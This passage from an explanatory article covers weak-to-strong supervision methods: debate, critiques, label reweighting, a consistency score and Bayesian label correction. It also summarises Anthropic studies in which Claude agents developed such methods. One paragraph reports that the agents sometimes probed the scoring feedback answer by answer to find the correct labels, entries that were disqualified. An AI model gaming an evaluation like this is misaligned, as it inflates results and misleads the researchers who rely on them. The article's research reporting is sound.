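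Chan and colleagues choose training examples so that the four groups are as evenly represented as possible, and can then switch off the labels from any one group. They don't keep only the group with the most agreement, because the supervisors often agree on steps that are trivially easy. They report competitive performance with fewer labelled steps. However, if supervisors share a misconception about a whole topic, they will agree about every step that depends on it, and the scores will make those labels look like the most reliable ones in the set. The same would have happened with most of the pupils' answers to the question about the burning candle.

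### Adding answers that someone has checked

Clean labels avoid that problem, but people can usually supply them only for the easier questions. Burns and colleagues tested how well training on easy questions prepares models for harder ones by finetuning models on the correct moves for easy chess puzzles. The models did well on the test as a whole, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Results were more encouraging for language questions, where models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% did well on harder ones.

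Pupils face the same difficulty when they check a teacher against the answers at the back of a textbook. They can catch careless teaching this way, but a teacher who gets every listed exercise right may still be wrong about a harder topic. Clean labels can show where a supervisor goes wrong only if they include the kinds of questions it gets wrong. Li and Cai's calculation that a few hundred clean labels are enough to choose well among supervisors likewise assumes that the checked questions resemble the rest.

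Chan and colleagues instead use verified answers to label individual reasoning steps. They know the final answer to each biology question but not whether each step towards it is right. One of their weak supervisors continues the reasoning from a given step many times and marks the step as correct if at least half of the attempts reach the known answer. This produces many weak labels from one clean label, but it can approve a faulty step because a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

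A developer who trains without clean labels still needs some clean labels to check whether the training worked. EleutherAI points out that the same method can help on one task and not on another, and that nobody can tell whether it helped without answers more reliable than the supervisor's.

### Helping the supervisor to judge

In a debate, two strong models argue for different answers and the weak supervisor decides which has made the better case. The student then learns from these decisions. Debate is meant to help the supervisor recognise mistakes they couldn't have found alone, because the opposing model points them out. A refutation text also compares a wrong account with a right one, but its author knows which is right, whereas the supervisor of a debate doesn't and may choose the more persuasive side.

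Even if debate makes the labels more accurate, the student may not benefit much. The student would have filtered out most random errors anyway, so debate has to remove the supervisor's systematic errors to make a large difference. An experiment on debate should therefore report which errors remain as well as how many, and should train a student on the resulting labels.

A related method has the strong model write critiques that help the supervisor reach a verdict. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested it in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report of an Anthropic study from April 2026, on predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The supervisor and student were Qwen models with half a billion and four billion parameters. Two researchers spent seven days tuning this and three other existing methods by hand. The best PGR they reached with any of them was 0.23, so training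 the student to write critiques recovered less than a quarter of the gap. The student may have been too small to write useful critiques, since Wen and colleagues note that methods involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on models of this size.

### Drawing out answers without labels

Another of the four methods built on the strong model's own answers from before training instead of weak labels, and it also scored no more than 0.23. In the earlier experiment by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, by contrast, a model classified bloggers by sex as accurately without labels as with correct ones. The student in the 2026 study was small and may not have learned enough beforehand about what makes an answer good. Ratings of chatbots also partly reflect taste, which a model can't always infer on its own, as the invented preference for poems about the sun showed.

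A model's own answers can still make good training material if something improves them first. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on AI agents that searched for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents got cleaner examples by adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote, to steer it away from flattery. Because the model wrote the examples itself, they contained no mistakes from a weaker teacher for it to copy.

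In a test from the same report, a weaker model directed a stronger one's training. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its usual alignment training. Its best method used just over 2,000 examples and closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on tests of behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. These percentages differ from PGR, which measures progress towards what the strong model could achieve with correct labels. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and could measure the effect of each, a great advantage over a supervisor that only gives labels.

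### What nine Claude agents found

In the April study, Anthropic gave the chatbot task to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 after the two researchers had finished. The agents devised methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. In five more days, they raised PGR from 0.23 to 0.97. This took about 800 hours of work across the nine agents and cost about $18,000.

Wen and colleagues don't say which method scored 0.97. The best one they describe scored 0.93, and it combines several ideas from the methods above:

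1. It shows the strong model each pair of answers in both orders and searches its internal activity for a signal that behaves like a judgment of quality. If the signal gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, it should give B a 20% chance when they swap places. This search needs no labels, but it can't tell which end of the signal means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels.
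2. It compares the signal with each weak label. Examples on which the two agree appear more often in training, and those on which they disagree become rare.
3. It finetunes the student on the weak labels of this reweighted set.
4. It makes small random changes to the student and moves it in the directions that make its answers more confident and more consistent.
5. It repeats all this 16 times from different starting points and combines the resulting students' answers, leaving out the extremes.

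The fourth step scores the student on each pair of answers as follows:

score = (1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

The student gives probability p to the first answer being better, and probability q to the answer that comes first after the two are swapped. A student with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. One that favours whichever answer comes first, with p and q both at 0.9, scores only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The score therefore penalises a common bias without using any labels. But a student that always prefers the longer answer is also consistent, and can score as highly as one that prefers the better answer. Like the confidence loss, this step works only if the student already tends to judge correctly.

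The agents could submit answers to the test as often as they liked, and each time they saw the PGR, which depends on the correct labels. No developer would have this feedback in the situation the experiment stands for. The agents used it to choose between methods, and sometimes abused it, for example by changing one answer at a time and watching the score to find out which answer was right. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. Even when the agents used the score honestly, they were picking methods that suited this test, so the 0.97 is partly a result of that selection.

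Performance on other tasks is a better guide. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging computer code, which was still twice what the researchers' methods had achieved on code. Another of the agents' top methods scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues think it failed because it relied heavily on the student's answers from before training, which were much poorer for code.

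Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using its normal training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, the trial used a different method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the most effective method would work on a large model.

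The method that Anthropic tried estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of question, then applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives answer A a 60% chance of being better, but the supervisor prefers B. If the supervisor chooses B in 90% of cases where B is better and 20% of cases where A is better, the chance that A is better falls to

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25

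On another kind of question, the supervisor might choose B in 80% of cases where B is better and in 60% where A is better. The same calculation then gives 0.36 / 0.68 ≈ 0.53, so A remains more likely even when the supervisor chooses B. A sensible pupil would treat a teacher who is reliable only on some topics the same way. The method has no correct answers for estimating the error rates, so it infers them from clues such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the student agrees. Sonnet 4's own preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences would have helped.

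### Could a supervisor predict its own mistakes?

Biology pupils tended to improve more on the questions where misconceptions were strongest if their teachers could predict pupils' common mistakes. A weak supervisor might similarly help a student model by describing the mistakes the supervisor itself tends to make.

A confidence score gives only part of this information. It can show that a label is doubtful, but not that the supervisor gives wrong answers to long questions with high confidence. Suppose 300 of the supervisor's 1,000 labels are wrong, and 150 of those mistakes are on the 200 longest questions. If the supervisor reported this weakness, the developer could drop those 200 labels, which would raise label accuracy from 70% to about 81% (650 / 800). The remaining mistakes would also no longer follow a pattern that the student could easily learn. The developer could instead spend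 a limited budget for clean labels on the long questions, or describe the weakness in an inoculation prompt.

Supervisors may not know their own systematic errors, just as teachers who believed a misconception couldn't identify it as the common mistake. But people can sometimes recognise a general tendency in themselves without noticing it in a particular case. For example, a rater may know that fluent writing impresses them and still overrate a fluent answer. Showing supervisors a small sample of their verified mistakes might help them describe what the mistakes have in common.

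None of the experiments described here has tested whether supervisors' descriptions of their own mistakes can reduce copying. The method that Anthropic tried on Sonnet 4 comes closest, but it estimates the supervisor's error rates without using the supervisor's own account of them. A direct test would have supervisors describe their typical mistakes and check whether the descriptions predict errors on new questions better than confidence scores do. Researchers could then give some students their own supervisor's description and others a description from a different supervisor. If only their own supervisor's description reduced copying, the benefit would have to come from its content and not from a general warning to be careful.
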